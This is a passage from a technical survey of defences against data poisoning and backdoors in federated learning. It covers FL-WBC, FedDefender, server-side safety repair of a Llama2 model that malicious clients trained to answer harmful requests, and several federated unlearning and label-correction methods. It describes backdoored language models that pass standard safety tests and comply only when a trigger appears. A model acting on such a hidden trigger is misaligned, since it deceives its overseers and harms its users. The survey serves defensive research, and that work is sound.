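### How well FL-WBC works

In the experiments, each round had a 10% chance of containing an attack. In rounds with an attack, five of the ten participants were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify either one particular image or ten. Sun, Li and colleagues counted the rounds until the attack wore off. They considered a single-image attack to have worn off when the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50%.

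With one image, the attack's effect lasted more than ten rounds under the median and the trimmed mean. This comparison puts both rules at a disadvantage, since they assume an honest majority and half the participants were malicious. FL-WBC removed the effect in one round when the clients had similar data and within five when their data were heterogeneous, while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. With the same loss of accuracy, clipping with noise on every parameter did not remove the effect within five rounds for similar data or ten for heterogeneous data.

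An attack on ten images was easier to counter, because attacking more images requires more directions in which the effect can stay hidden. FL-WBC removed the effect in one round, while median aggregation took five to eight. FL-WBC lowered accuracy by less than 3% when clients had similar data and by less than 10% when their data was heterogeneous. Adding enough noise to every parameter to remove the effect equally fast lowered accuracy by more than 9% and 40%, respectively.

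FL-WBC probably reduces accuracy more when clients have different kinds of data, because a direction that is flat for one client may matter to another. A clinic that never sees a certain disease has no data showing that the parameters for it are useful, so it adds noise to them. Sun, Li and colleagues explain that clients with only a few kinds of samples train only part of the model, which leaves more flat directions.

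The FL-WBC paper also argues that the defense should work against backdoors, because its derivation makes no assumption about the attacker's goal. That seems reasonable for a malicious client who attacks and then leaves, but its experiments tested only attacks on chosen images, with no triggers.

The method probably fails when honest clients hold the poisoned samples themselves. Fitting those samples depends on the backdoor, so while the clients are learning it, the loss is not flat in the directions that encode it. The clients would then add no noise to some of the backdoor's parameters, and their own training would restore the backdoor wherever noise had weakened it.

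### Training with a corrupted global model

*FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) also changes how honest clients train, but it defends against attacks that make the whole model worse. It combines a local meta-update with distillation from the global model.

The meta-update trains the client's model to stay accurate after a harmful training step. For each batch, the client proceeds as follows:

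1. It gives each sample the label of a random one of its ten nearest neighbours, judged by the model's internal features. Most neighbours have the same label, so only about 5% to 20% of the labels become wrong.
2. It takes one training step on this corrupted batch, which moves the parameters from w to a temporary w̃.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss at w̃ on the same batch with its original labels.
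4. It returns to w and applies that gradient there.

In symbols:

w̃ = w − η ∇ℓ(w; corrupted batch)

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w̃; original batch)

Nearest neighbours, which earlier helped correct flipped labels, here help the client create plausible label errors. The client then discards the model that learned from those errors. Park and colleagues compare this procedure to vaccination.

In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another model's outputs. A client with unusual data can use the global model in this way to keep its own model from drifting too far from everyone else's, but it may also copy an attacker's errors. FedDefender therefore mixes the global model's prediction F(x) with the client's own label y:

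ŷ = (1 − α) y + α F(x)

The weight α is the cosine similarity between y and F(x). Take a picture of a cat, with the classes cat, dog and car, so that y = (1, 0, 0). If the global model predicts (0.8, 0.2, 0), α is 0.97 and the client trains towards (0.81, 0.19, 0). If a corrupted global model predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), α is only 0.12 and the target is (0.89, 0.01, 0.10). (This leaves out an adjustment to how confident the global model's prediction is.)

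The client uses these targets to train an extra classifier attached to a middle layer, because later layers memorise errors more easily. The rest of the model then learns from this classifier.

This works only if the client's labels are correct. Suppose an outsider has planted the same cat picture with the label "car" in an honest client's data, and the global model still correctly predicts (0.8, 0.2, 0). The cosine similarity between this prediction and the "car" label is 0, so the client ignores the global model and trains on the wrong label. FedDefender helps honest clients with clean data resist a bad global model, but it doesn't use a good global model to correct poisoned data.

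The main tests used 20 clients with heterogeneous data, four of which were malicious. Half of the clients took part in each round. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last five of 100 rounds.

| Rule on the server | Label flipping | With FedDefender | A Little Is Enough | With FedDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.8% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| Median | 62.0% | 73.0% | 55.7% | 60.6% |
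| Trimmed mean | 75.5% | 81.1% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
| Norm bound | 67.4% | 74.1% | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.1% | 81.9% | 41.5% | 46.3% |

FedDefender helped in every case, but it couldn't make up for a server rule that had failed. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, plain averaging with FedDefender did far better than any other combination in the table. Multi-Krum without FedDefender averaged 75.8% in its best five rounds before falling to 41.5%, so an operator who kept earlier models and had clean test data could have avoided much of that loss.

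The 17% to 20% gains that Park and colleagues advertise are relative increases. Under label flipping, the gains across four image datasets were between 0.2 and 11 percentage points. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the attack, because distillation from the global model also helps when clients' data differ.

There is better evidence that the cautious form of distillation works as intended. With ordinary distillation, the clients' models were more similar to the corrupted global model (0.61) than to one computed without the attackers (0.55). With FedDefender, they were more similar to the clean model (0.64) than to the corrupted one (0.53).

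Park and colleagues also tested FL-WBC against label flipping, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.3% with the defense and 68.8% without it. A method that removes a few planted misclassifications therefore doesn't necessarily help against general damage. The FedDefender paper has no evidence about backdoors. A malicious client can skip either method, so both depend on enough honest clients taking part. FedDefender also requires at least one extra gradient computation per batch, which is a heavier burden for phones than for hospitals.

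### Repairing the model on the server

The server can also let clients train as usual, then repair the combined model by training it further on data the server is allowed to see. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a language model that had learned to answer harmful requests.

In the attack by Ye and colleagues, malicious clients train normally on pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. They can take these pairs from publicly available safety datasets or generate them with another language model. The resulting updates are hard to distinguish from honest ones because ordinary instruction data also train the model to answer in detail without refusing. When Ye and colleagues compared ten clients' updates by cosine similarity, the malicious clients did not form a cluster, and Krum gave two honest clients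 a weight of zero. An honest client that had unknowingly collected many such pairs would send a similar update.

To repair the combined model, the server fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples after the last round. Some pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary questions with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. The server can take the examples from an existing dataset or have a language model write them, either an external one or the one being repaired. When a model writes the refusals, the server adds a note to each harmful request saying that the request is unsafe.

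The experiments used Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023, with seven honest and three malicious clients, each holding 500 samples. Three clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge considered safe, for each of two chat datasets used by the honest clients. Helpfulness is a benchmark score for the model trained with LMSYS-Chat.

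| | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Safe answers, WildChat | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66% | 43% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26% | 12% | 4.14 |
| Attack, Krum | 28% | 9% | 4.16 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44% | 18% | 4.11 |
| Repair with data from an external model | 84% | 82% | 4.23 |
| Repair with data from the model itself | 73% | 58% | 3.73 |

None of the six aggregation defences raised the judge's score by more than two percentage points in these settings, while repair with external data raised it by 58 and 70 points. Repair with the existing dataset raised it much less, and when the damaged model generated its own repair examples, it lost some helpfulness.

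The models repaired with generated data, whether from an external model or from the model itself, were safer than the unattacked ones, so the repair must have done more than undo the attack. The honest clients' chat data apparently left the model fairly unsafe, and the repair added safety training it would have needed anyway. The result for LMSYS-Chat was less favourable on a simpler test that matches answers against fixed text patterns, with scores of 83% without an attack, 50% after the attack and 77% after the repair with external data.

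The repair also worked in larger federations with the same share of attackers. With 100 clients, the judge's score rose from 9% to 82%. The repair took 500 training steps on the server, compared with 3,000 steps by all the clients together. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Llama2.

Repair has two advantages over filtering. The server needs only the combined model, so it can use secure aggregation. Repair can also work regardless of how many clients contributed the harmful samples or whether they did so knowingly, provided that the server's data address that kind of damage. But repair has to come last, because further rounds with the same clients could bring the damage back.

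More recent work tries to repair models with much less data, though it addresses services where one provider fine-tunes a model on data a customer uploads, not federated learning. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), mixing safety examples into the training data usually requires many of them. A method called BackdoorAlign needs only 11. The provider puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of each safety example, so the model learns to associate the prefix with safe behaviour, in effect creating a backdoor that serves the defender. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) aims to patch a fine-tuned model with a single example.

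These results may not carry over to federated learning. A provider that runs the model can add the secret prefix to every request. In a federation, clients usually receive the model and run it themselves, so they would need the prefix too, and a malicious client could leave it out.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Ye and colleagues knew that the model had started to answer dangerous requests, so they could generate such requests and teach it to refuse them. If the model has a hidden backdoor instead, the server may not know the trigger or the harmful output.

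The formula behind FL-WBC shows why fine-tuning on clean data can fail. If H is now computed on the server's clean data, the part of the attack that survives each step is again (I − ηH)δ. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions correctly, so training on examples without the trigger may barely change the parameters that hold the backdoor. In that case Hδ is close to zero, and the backdoor can survive long fine-tuning.

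The server might include the trigger in its repair data by chance. This is quite likely for a common word like "Firstly", the trigger in the earlier example, and a few clean answers to questions containing it might weaken the backdoor. But if the trigger is a rare phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 generated examples, a repair set of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

A vague idea of the harm is not enough either. An operator who worries about malicious links could train the model on answers without links, but the model already gives such answers when the trigger is absent. The operator would have to find inputs that produce the link, which is almost as hard as finding the trigger.

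Safety tests have the same weakness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that poisoned examples can teach a model to comply with unsafe requests only in specific contexts. Such a model could refuse every request in a standard test, both before and after the repair. The survey recommends running a fixed set of safety tests after every fine-tuning, but adds that there is still no reliable way to certify that a safe model remains safe after local fine-tuning. Clients often adapt the finished model to their own data, which can reintroduce the backdoor after the server's repair if those data contain the poisoned samples.

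## Removing a poisoned contribution after training

If the operator of a federation finds out which client a backdoor came from, it can try to remove everything that client contributed, without knowing the trigger. Federated unlearning means removing the effect of a client, or of some samples, from a federated model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, but it is also useful against poisoning. Detectors usually need several rounds of updates to flag a client with confidence. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that by then the client has often already poisoned the model.

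The server can remove a poisoned contribution by retraining the model without the client that sent it, but then all the other clients have to repeat the whole training. Going back to an earlier copy of the model would take less work, but the server doesn't know in which round the attack began.

### Why subtracting the updates is not enough

A server that has stored every update could subtract the malicious client's share from the final model, but a two-round example shows how this goes wrong. Three hospitals have equal weight, and the model has one parameter w, which starts at 0. Hospital A is malicious. Hospitals B and C are honest and have the same data. Their local training always moves w halfway to 1, so each sends an update of 0.5 × (1 − w).

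| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w at the start | 0 | 2 |
| A sends | 5 | 4 |
| B and C each send | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average update | 2 | 1 |
| w at the end | 2 | 3 |

A's share of the final value is 5/3 + 4/3 = 3, so subtracting it gives 0. If B and C had trained without A, w would have been 0.5 after the first round and 0.75 after the second. Subtraction gives the wrong value because B and C's second-round updates pulled w back from 2 to correct A's error, and that correction stays in the total after the server removes the error.

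Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, call this dependence "forward coupling". When they removed one of 20 ordinary clients and added up the remaining clients' stored updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.8%, compared with about 57% after retraining. When Cao and colleagues used the same method to remove attackers, the model did little better than random guessing, probably because the attackers had distorted the honest clients' later updates much more than an ordinary client would.

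### FedEraser

FedEraser, the method of Liu and colleagues, reuses the length of each old update but recalculates its direction. During training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals, for example in every second round. To remove a client, it returns to the initial model and repeats these steps for each stored round:

1. The remaining clients train the reconstructed model briefly, for example with half the usual number of local passes, and send their new updates Û.
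2. The server gives each new update the length of the client's stored update U:

   Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û / ‖Û‖

3. It averages the results and adds them to the model.

The first stored round needs no new training, because the removed client had not yet influenced the initial model.

In the example, with both rounds stored, the first round again gives 0.5. In the second, B and C train from 0.5, and their new updates point towards a higher w. Their stored updates had a length of 0.5, so w becomes 1.0. This is closer to 0.75 than subtraction's result of 0, but it overshoots because the update length still comes from the training that included A.

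FedEraser should be four times as fast as retraining when it uses half the rounds and half the local training. In tests on four datasets, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast, and its accuracy differed from that of retraining by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Longer storage intervals made it faster but seemed to leave more of the removed client's influence in the model.

Liu and colleagues removed ordinary clients and didn't test whether FedEraser eliminates a backdoor. FedEraser probably would eliminate one if the operator had found every attacker, since the reconstruction would then never add an attacker's update.

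### FedRecover

FedRecover also starts again from the initial model, but the server estimates most of the honest clients' updates itself. It stores the global model w̄ and every client's update ḡ from each round. If the reconstructed model has now reached ŵ, the estimate of a client's update is

ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

where H describes how the client's update changes as the model changes. In the example, H is −0.5, because the honest update falls by 0.5 when w rises by 1. After the first reconstructed round, ŵ is 0.5, whereas the old model was at 2. The estimate for the second round is −0.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 − 2) = 0.25, which gives the correct final value of 0.75.

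The result is exact only because the update in this example is a linear function of w. In a neural network, the server has to approximate the effect of H from earlier rounds in which the clients computed their updates exactly, and its errors can build up. By default, the clients therefore compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. They also do so whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. Not counting these extra updates, a training run of 2,000 rounds requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds of client work, 89% fewer than the full 2,000.

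In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the attack success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average. Against an attack meant to degrade the whole model, FedRecover was about as accurate as retraining even when the detector missed up to half of the malicious clients, except with plain averaging when it missed 40% or more. FedRecover saved less work when clients' data differed more, because more of the estimates looked abnormal.

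The server needed up to 200 GB of extra storage in these tests. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients taking part in 100 rounds each would require about 100 TB, even for a small image model. A bigger obstacle for phones is probably that FedEraser and FedRecover both need the same clients to come back and compute new updates, and a phone that took part once may never return.

### FedUP

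FedUP avoids the long history. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, use only the models that clients sent in the last round before unlearning, along with the global model from the round before. The server averages the malicious clients' models to get m and the honest clients' models to get b. It then scores each parameter j:

score[j] = (m[j] − b[j])² · |w[j]|

Here w is the earlier global model. The published pseudo-code omits the absolute value, but the explanation refers to the weight's magnitude. A parameter scores highly if the two groups differ on it and it has a large magnitude in the model. If m[j] = 0.9, b[j] = 0.3 and w[j] = 0.5, the score is 0.18. With w[j] = 0.05, it is 0.018.

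The server averages the honest models and sets the highest-scoring parameters in each convolutional and fully connected layer to zero. The remaining clients then train normally for a few rounds to repair the damage from pruning. Pruning worked best at about 10% when the clients had similar data and at 3% to 6% when their data were heterogeneous.

The tests used 5, 10 or 20 clients, of which either 30% or just under half were malicious. In the label-flipping attack, each malicious client swapped 10% of its labels and left the rest correct. It chose the classes that the model already confused most often, which made the attack harder to spot. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data. The middle columns show how often the model predicted the attackers' labels on their altered data.

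| Clients (malicious) | Before | After FedUP | After retraining | Recovery rounds, FedUP | Rounds to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | 44% | 4% | 4% | 1 | 32 |
| 10 (3) | 30% | 6% | 8% | 2 | 37 |
| 10 (4) | 23% | 9% | 10% | 2 | 43 |
| 20 (6) | 37% | 11% | 11% | 4 | 75 |
| 20 (9) | 29% | 8% | 7% | 2 | 66 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most two percentage points. In a separate test with backdoors, FedUP reduced the model's accuracy on the attackers' data from 73–93% to 2–5% within three recovery rounds. Excluding the malicious clients without pruning did not fully remove the backdoor within ten rounds.

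Romandini and colleagues also tested the mistaken removal of an honest client in the backdoor setting, which left either 9 clients, 4 of them malicious, or 19 clients, 9 of them malicious. Test accuracy fell by no more than two points and settled within two to five rounds. Accuracy on the removed client's data fell from 87–99% to 80–86%, so the model kept most of what it had learned from that client. Accuracy might fall further for a clinic with unusual patients, because the other clinics could not restore the pruned parameters from their own data.

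FedUP's reliance on a single round is also a weakness. In the tests, the malicious clients are still attacking in that round. If they had planted a backdoor earlier and then behaved honestly, their last models might reveal little about which parameters to prune.

In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a short window of the malicious clients' updates. The server uses these and a substitute dataset to compute updates that cancel the malicious directions, and honest clients then fine-tune the model. On three datasets, this brought attack success rates close to zero in far fewer rounds than retraining, but the server needs suitable data of its own.

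### Secure aggregation and attacks on unlearning

As designed, FedEraser, FedRecover and FedUP conflict with secure aggregation, because a server that received only sums has no separate record of the honest clients' updates. The server can still retrain from scratch, which requires only the sum of the remaining clients' new updates.

Some changes might reduce the conflict. After the first round, FedEraser uses only the length of each old update, so clients could store these lengths themselves and rescale their new updates before secure aggregation. FedUP needs only two averages, so an operator that already knew which clients to remove could run one more round with secure aggregation applied separately to those clients and to the rest. But a client alone in its group would have no protection, which matters if it turns out to be honest. FedRecover looks harder to adapt, because it estimates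 each client's updates from that client's own history.

Storing updates also creates a privacy risk. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that someone who broke into the server after training would find the whole history, which could help them reconstruct clients' data.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning itself. Wang, Liu and Ma (2025) show in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* that malicious clients can keep the model poisoned through the updates they send during unlearning. Their defence has the server estimate clients' updates and filter the estimates. According to *BadFU* (2025), a malicious client can also misuse requests to delete its own samples. To stop attackers from triggering one removal after another, FedUP sets a minimum number of rounds between removals, for example ten.

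### Removing individual samples

Suppose clinic B is honest and discovers 6 poisoned records among its 300. Only the clinic can calculate how these records affect the model, so it has to take part in removing them.

An honest client can help with removal in ways that a malicious one would not. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), a later paper than Liu and colleagues' with the same main title, the departing client first reverses its own training by changing the model to increase the loss on its data. It keeps the model within a fixed distance of a reference model based on the other clients' models. The other clients then train for a few rounds. This method removes all of a client's data, but clinic B could perhaps do something similar with only its six poisoned records.

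*f-FUM* (2026) tests the removal of individual samples. Each of 5 or 10 clients asks the federation to forget 2% of its data, equivalent to 6 records out of 300. Depending on the test, these samples are clean, carry a backdoor or have confused labels. There seems to be little federated research on the harder case, in which clients have found only some of the poisoned samples.

### When some of the poison remains undiscovered

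Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied this problem for a developer who holds all the data. If Sₘ is the set of manipulated samples and S_f the part that the developer has found, the share found is

α = |S_f| / |Sₘ|

The aim is to correct the model's behaviour on all the affected inputs without making it worse on others. When people ask for their private data to be deleted, the developer knows exactly which samples to remove, so the ideal is to retrain the model without them. After poisoning, however, retraining would reuse any poisoned samples that haven't been found.

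Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by poisoning 500 of its 50,000 training images. Retraining without the discovered images didn't help unless the developer had found at least 80% of the 500, leaving at most 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the data. The pattern was similar when only 0.2% of the training data was poisoned initially, so a backdoor evidently needs very few samples.

Suppose ten clinics each hold 300 records, including 6 poisoned with the same trigger. Seven clinics find and delete all their poisoned records, while the other three find none. This removes 70% of the poison, but if the CIFAR-10 result carries over, the backdoor could be as effective after retraining as it was before.

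Another method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the parameters that affect the loss much more strongly on the discovered samples than on the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor even when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images, but it also reduced accuracy on other inputs by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Dampening failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped half the cat and dog labels. They attribute this to the confusion between cats and dogs being spread over many parameters, whereas a backdoor depends heavily on a few. The highest ratios were around 800 for the backdoor and below 200 for the swapped labels. Retraining, however, improved steadily as the developer found more of the mislabelled images.

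The best method therefore depends on the kind of poison. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing five unlearning methods on several kinds of label error, again with all the data in one place. When the errors were images that belonged to none of the available classes, even retraining on the cleaned data gave lower accuracy than leaving them in.

Dampening could, in principle, suit a federation with interspersed poison. Each clinic could measure how much each parameter affects the model's output on its own data, and the server would need only the totals, which secure aggregation can provide. The poisoned records found at one clinic might then help remove a backdoor that undiscovered records at other clinics had reinforced. But Goel and colleagues assume the discovered samples are a random selection of all the poisoned ones. If the clinics' records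 contained different triggers, the records found at clinic B might not help remove the backdoors tied to the other triggers.

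## Correction carried out by the clients

An honest client can see its own records, so it can delete or relabel poisoned samples as a developer with all the data could. But it has few samples, and recognising the bad ones takes many. *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used DivideMix, an established method for training on wrongly labelled data, to measure this problem. The experiment had 100 clients, most of which had random labels on at least half of their images. DivideMix produced a model with 94% accuracy when all the images were in one place, but 68% when each client ran it on its own images. Federated averaging without any correction reached 72%.

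Clients therefore need help from one another. In most client-side methods, they exchange summaries of their data, and each client uses the summaries to judge its own samples. Much of this work deals with accidental labelling errors, which are easier to correct than a backdoor.

### Relabelling accidental errors

FedCorr, the method of Xu and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The clients take turns training the shared model. Along with its update, each client sends the server a single number that describes how scattered its model's predictions are.
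2. When every client has had a turn, the server adds each client's new score to its earlier ones and divides the clients into a clean group and a noisy group.
3. Each noisy client separates its samples with a large loss from the rest. It gives the worst of them the label that the shared model predicts, if the model is confident enough. Steps 1 to 3 then repeat, five times in the tests on CIFAR-10.
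4. The clients with an estimated 10% or less of wrong labels train the model further by themselves, and the other clients use the improved model to correct more labels.
5. All clients train together on the corrected data with federated averaging.

The score in step 1 is the local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the predictions fill. If doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach, the points lie along a line and the dimension is 1. If it quadruples the number, they lie on a surface and the dimension is 2. For a prediction whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁, …, r_k, the largest being r_max, the estimate is

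LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_max)]

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.44. The client averages the LID over all its samples. Wrong labels raise this average because they spread the predictions in many directions, whereas with correct labels the predictions gather tightly around one point per class.

In step 3, the loss of a sample is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label. Suppose a cat photograph has the label "truck", and the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "truck" and 0.95 to "cat". The loss is 3.9, which is large, so the client changes the label to "cat". The client does this locally and sends no images or features.

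The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all 100 clients had similar data. Each noisy client had random labels on 50% to 100% of its images.

| | No noisy clients | About 40% noisy | About 60% noisy | About 80% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.1% | 88.3% | 81.2% | 72.0% |
| FedCorr | 93.8% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| FedCorr without relabelling | 92.9% | 93.6% | 91.8% | 88.8% |

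FedCorr did very well, but relabelling added less than two percentage points to its accuracy, and other parts of the method mattered more. In the noisiest case, accuracy fell to 72.7% without the one-at-a-time training and to 83.3% without mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels.

FedCorr's gain was also much smaller on real labelling errors. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs that contains such errors, it reached 72.6%, compared with 70.5% for plain averaging. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a client that joins late starts with a low total score, so the server may wrongly classify it as clean. The repeated turns also suit hospitals better than phones.

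### Comparing features instead of predictions

FedCorr is somewhat circular because the model that corrects the labels was trained on some of the wrong ones. Two newer methods use the model's internal features instead.

In *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), each client finds the main direction of the features for each label. With correct labels, the directions for "cat" and "dog" are far apart. If some samples labelled "dog" are really cats, the two directions move closer together. Each client sends the server two numbers that summarise how similar its directions are, and the server uses them to separate clean clients from noisy ones.

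The clean clients' directions then serve as references. A noisy client computes two scores for each sample with features z and each possible label c:

fit(c) = |z · v_c|

misfit(c) = ‖zᵀV_c‖ / √L

Here v_c is the clean clients' main direction for the label, and V_c contains L further directions along which clean samples with that label should have only small components. The client changes the sample's label only if one label has both the highest fit and the lowest misfit. Gholami and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with completely random label errors.

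Zhong, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *FedCova*, object to relying on clean clients, because there may be few of them and they may lack some of the classes. In their method, every client summarises how the features for each label vary together, and the server combines the summaries into one classifier. Clients then use this classifier to correct their labels. A client that used only its own model might fail to correct wrong labels that the model had memorised. Zhong and colleagues also train the features to tolerate some error, so that a few wrong labels distort them less.

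The experiments on these methods used artificial and real label noise. A backdoor is a harder test because the attacker wants the false labels to form a pattern that the model learns.

### Why a poisoned model confirms false labels

In the earlier example, an attacker puts a small mark on pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". Once the shared model has learned the backdoor, it might give "bird" a probability of 0.99 for a marked car. The loss is then only 0.01, so FedCorr leaves the sample alone. If the client checked the label anyway, the model would again predict "bird".

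Relabelling could even create new poisoned samples. Suppose the client also holds a picture of a car, correctly labelled "car", that happens to carry a similar mark. The backdoored model might give "car" a probability of 0.005, so the loss is 5.3. FedCorr would then flag the correct label as wrong and change it to "bird" with high confidence. The risk is higher with common triggers such as "Firstly", which also occur in clean data.

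Starting correction early probably doesn't help. FedCorr builds on the observation that models tend to learn the true pattern first and memorise wrong labels later. But *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*, the study of federated instruction tuning described earlier, notes that models often learn a backdoor faster than the main task. The push towards the backdoor rises quickly and peaks, then fades because the loss on triggered inputs has become minimal. By the time the model is good enough to correct labels, it may well have learned the trigger too.

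FedCorr's 10% threshold is also a problem. Clinic B, with 6 poisoned records among 300, would have only 2% wrong labels and count as clean. Its records would then help train the model that corrects the other clients' labels.

These objections follow from how FedCorr and backdoors work, but no one seems to have tested FedCorr against a backdoor directly. The objections don't apply to a model that has never learned the trigger, so a federation with a trustworthy older model could use it for relabelling if that model was already accurate enough on the task.

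### Checking labels against simpler features

A network's early layers respond mostly to shapes and textures, so a marked car still resembles other cars in those layers, even if a later layer associates the mark with birds. In *Try to Avoid Attacks*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) use this in a filter for medical devices. Each client groups its samples by their early-layer features, with one cluster per class, and sends the cluster centres to the server, which combines them into shared centres. Each client then finds the most common label in each cluster and deletes the samples with any other label.

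If a cluster contains 50 pictures labelled "car" and 3 labelled "bird", the client deletes the 3. It could perhaps relabel them as cars instead, but in Chen and colleagues' method it only deletes them.

They tested the filter with ten clients on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The table gives the attack success rates.

| | Digits, flipped labels | Digits, backdoor | X-rays, flipped labels | X-rays, backdoor |
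|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 14.4% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 19.7% |
| Krum | 11.4% | 3.5% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Client-side filter | 2.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

The filter was clearly better against flipped labels. Krum was slightly better against backdoors, but the filter kept more accuracy. Under the backdoor attack on the digits, the model was 86.2% accurate with the filter and 81.5% with Krum. Both figures are low for such an easy dataset, so the comparison might change with a better-trained model.

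Raising the share of attackers from 25% to 75% of participating clients only increased the backdoor's success rate on the digits from 5.3% to 9.4%. But every client runs the filter in the published algorithm, so these attackers behave like honest clients with poisoned data, whereas a malicious client would keep its poisoned samples.

The filter works only if samples that look alike normally have the same label. In the earlier hospital example, it would probably delete the samples from the three patients with the rare disease. It also misses clean-label poisoning, in which the label matches the picture. It has no obvious equivalent for a language model's training data, in which nearly every question has a different answer.

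*TriGuard-FL* describes another client-side filter with a similar weakness. The server sends out a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the features of all clients' data, and each client keeps a sample with features z only if

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) < γ

The filter measures each sample's squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Unusual samples are far from the mean, whether they are poisoned or merely rare. Clients add noise to the means and covariances they send back to the server. The published algorithm optimistically assumes that even malicious clients run the filter on their poisoned data.

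### How little interspersed poison a backdoor needs

Many defences assume that honest clients have clean data. *SCRUB-FL*, for example, states this assumption explicitly and also requires an honest majority. Zhao and colleagues studied federated instruction tuning without the clean-data assumption. Their ten clients were all honest and had similar data, but an outsider had planted poisoned samples in it.

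When every client had the same proportion of poisoned records, 2% (equivalent to six records out of 300) was enough for an attack success rate above 70%. At 6% or more, the rate levelled off near 95%, while accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

The attack success rate also depended on the number of affected clients. With 10% poison at each affected client, it was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were. The attack needed less poison per client when more clients were affected.

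Krum and FreqFed, which looks for frequency patterns in the updates, kept the attack success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the clients were affected, but both failed above half. FoundationFL, in which the server adds artificial updates to the clients' real ones and takes something like a median, did not stop the attack in either case. This fits the earlier algebra of a common shift.

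Zhao and colleagues also split the combined update into a part that points towards the backdoor and the rest, and divided the squared length of the first by that of the second. In the earlier two-parameter example, where every client sent (0.9, 0.6) and the second parameter controlled the backdoor, the ratio would be 0.36 / 0.81 = 0.44. In the experiments, it rose early in training and later fell. By then, the affected clients' updates looked much like the clean ones, so a server that starts checking late may find nothing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that data cleaning by the clients deserves more research.

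### How ProtegoFed finds poisoned samples

ProtegoFed is a client-side filter for this situation. Three of its developers also worked on the study of interspersed poison. Zhao and colleagues assume that the server and all clients are honest and want to remove the poison. The server needs no clean dataset.

They began by having each client run GraCeFul, a recent detector for developers who hold all the data. With ten clients and 10% poison at each, GraCeFul found only 49% of the poisoned samples in one test and 66% in another. One client missed all of its poisoned samples, and another flagged many clean ones. ProtegoFed therefore adds an exchange of summaries. It runs once, before training begins:

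1. Each client computes the per-sample gradient of every sample, but only for 16,384 parameters in the model's last layer.
2. It rewrites each gradient as a combination of slow and fast waves with a discrete cosine transform. The results are the sample's frequency features.
3. It compresses each sample's features to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. It then clusters the samples with two algorithms and keeps the result with the better-separated clusters.
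4. It averages the frequency features in its largest cluster and sends this average, called a centroid, to the server.
5. The server clusters the centroids in the same way, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the result, the global centroid, to all clients.
6. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as if it were another sample and clusters everything again. It keeps the samples in the same cluster as the global centroid and deletes the rest.

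The centroids in steps 4 and 5 use the full frequency features because each client's UMAP produces its own coordinates, which the server couldn't compare across clients.

To see what the exchange adds, suppose each sample's gradient is a single number, close to 1 for clean samples and close to 9 for poisoned ones.

| Hospital | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Centroid of the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
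| North | 95 | 5 | 1.1 |
| East | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| South | 30 | 70 | 9.0 |

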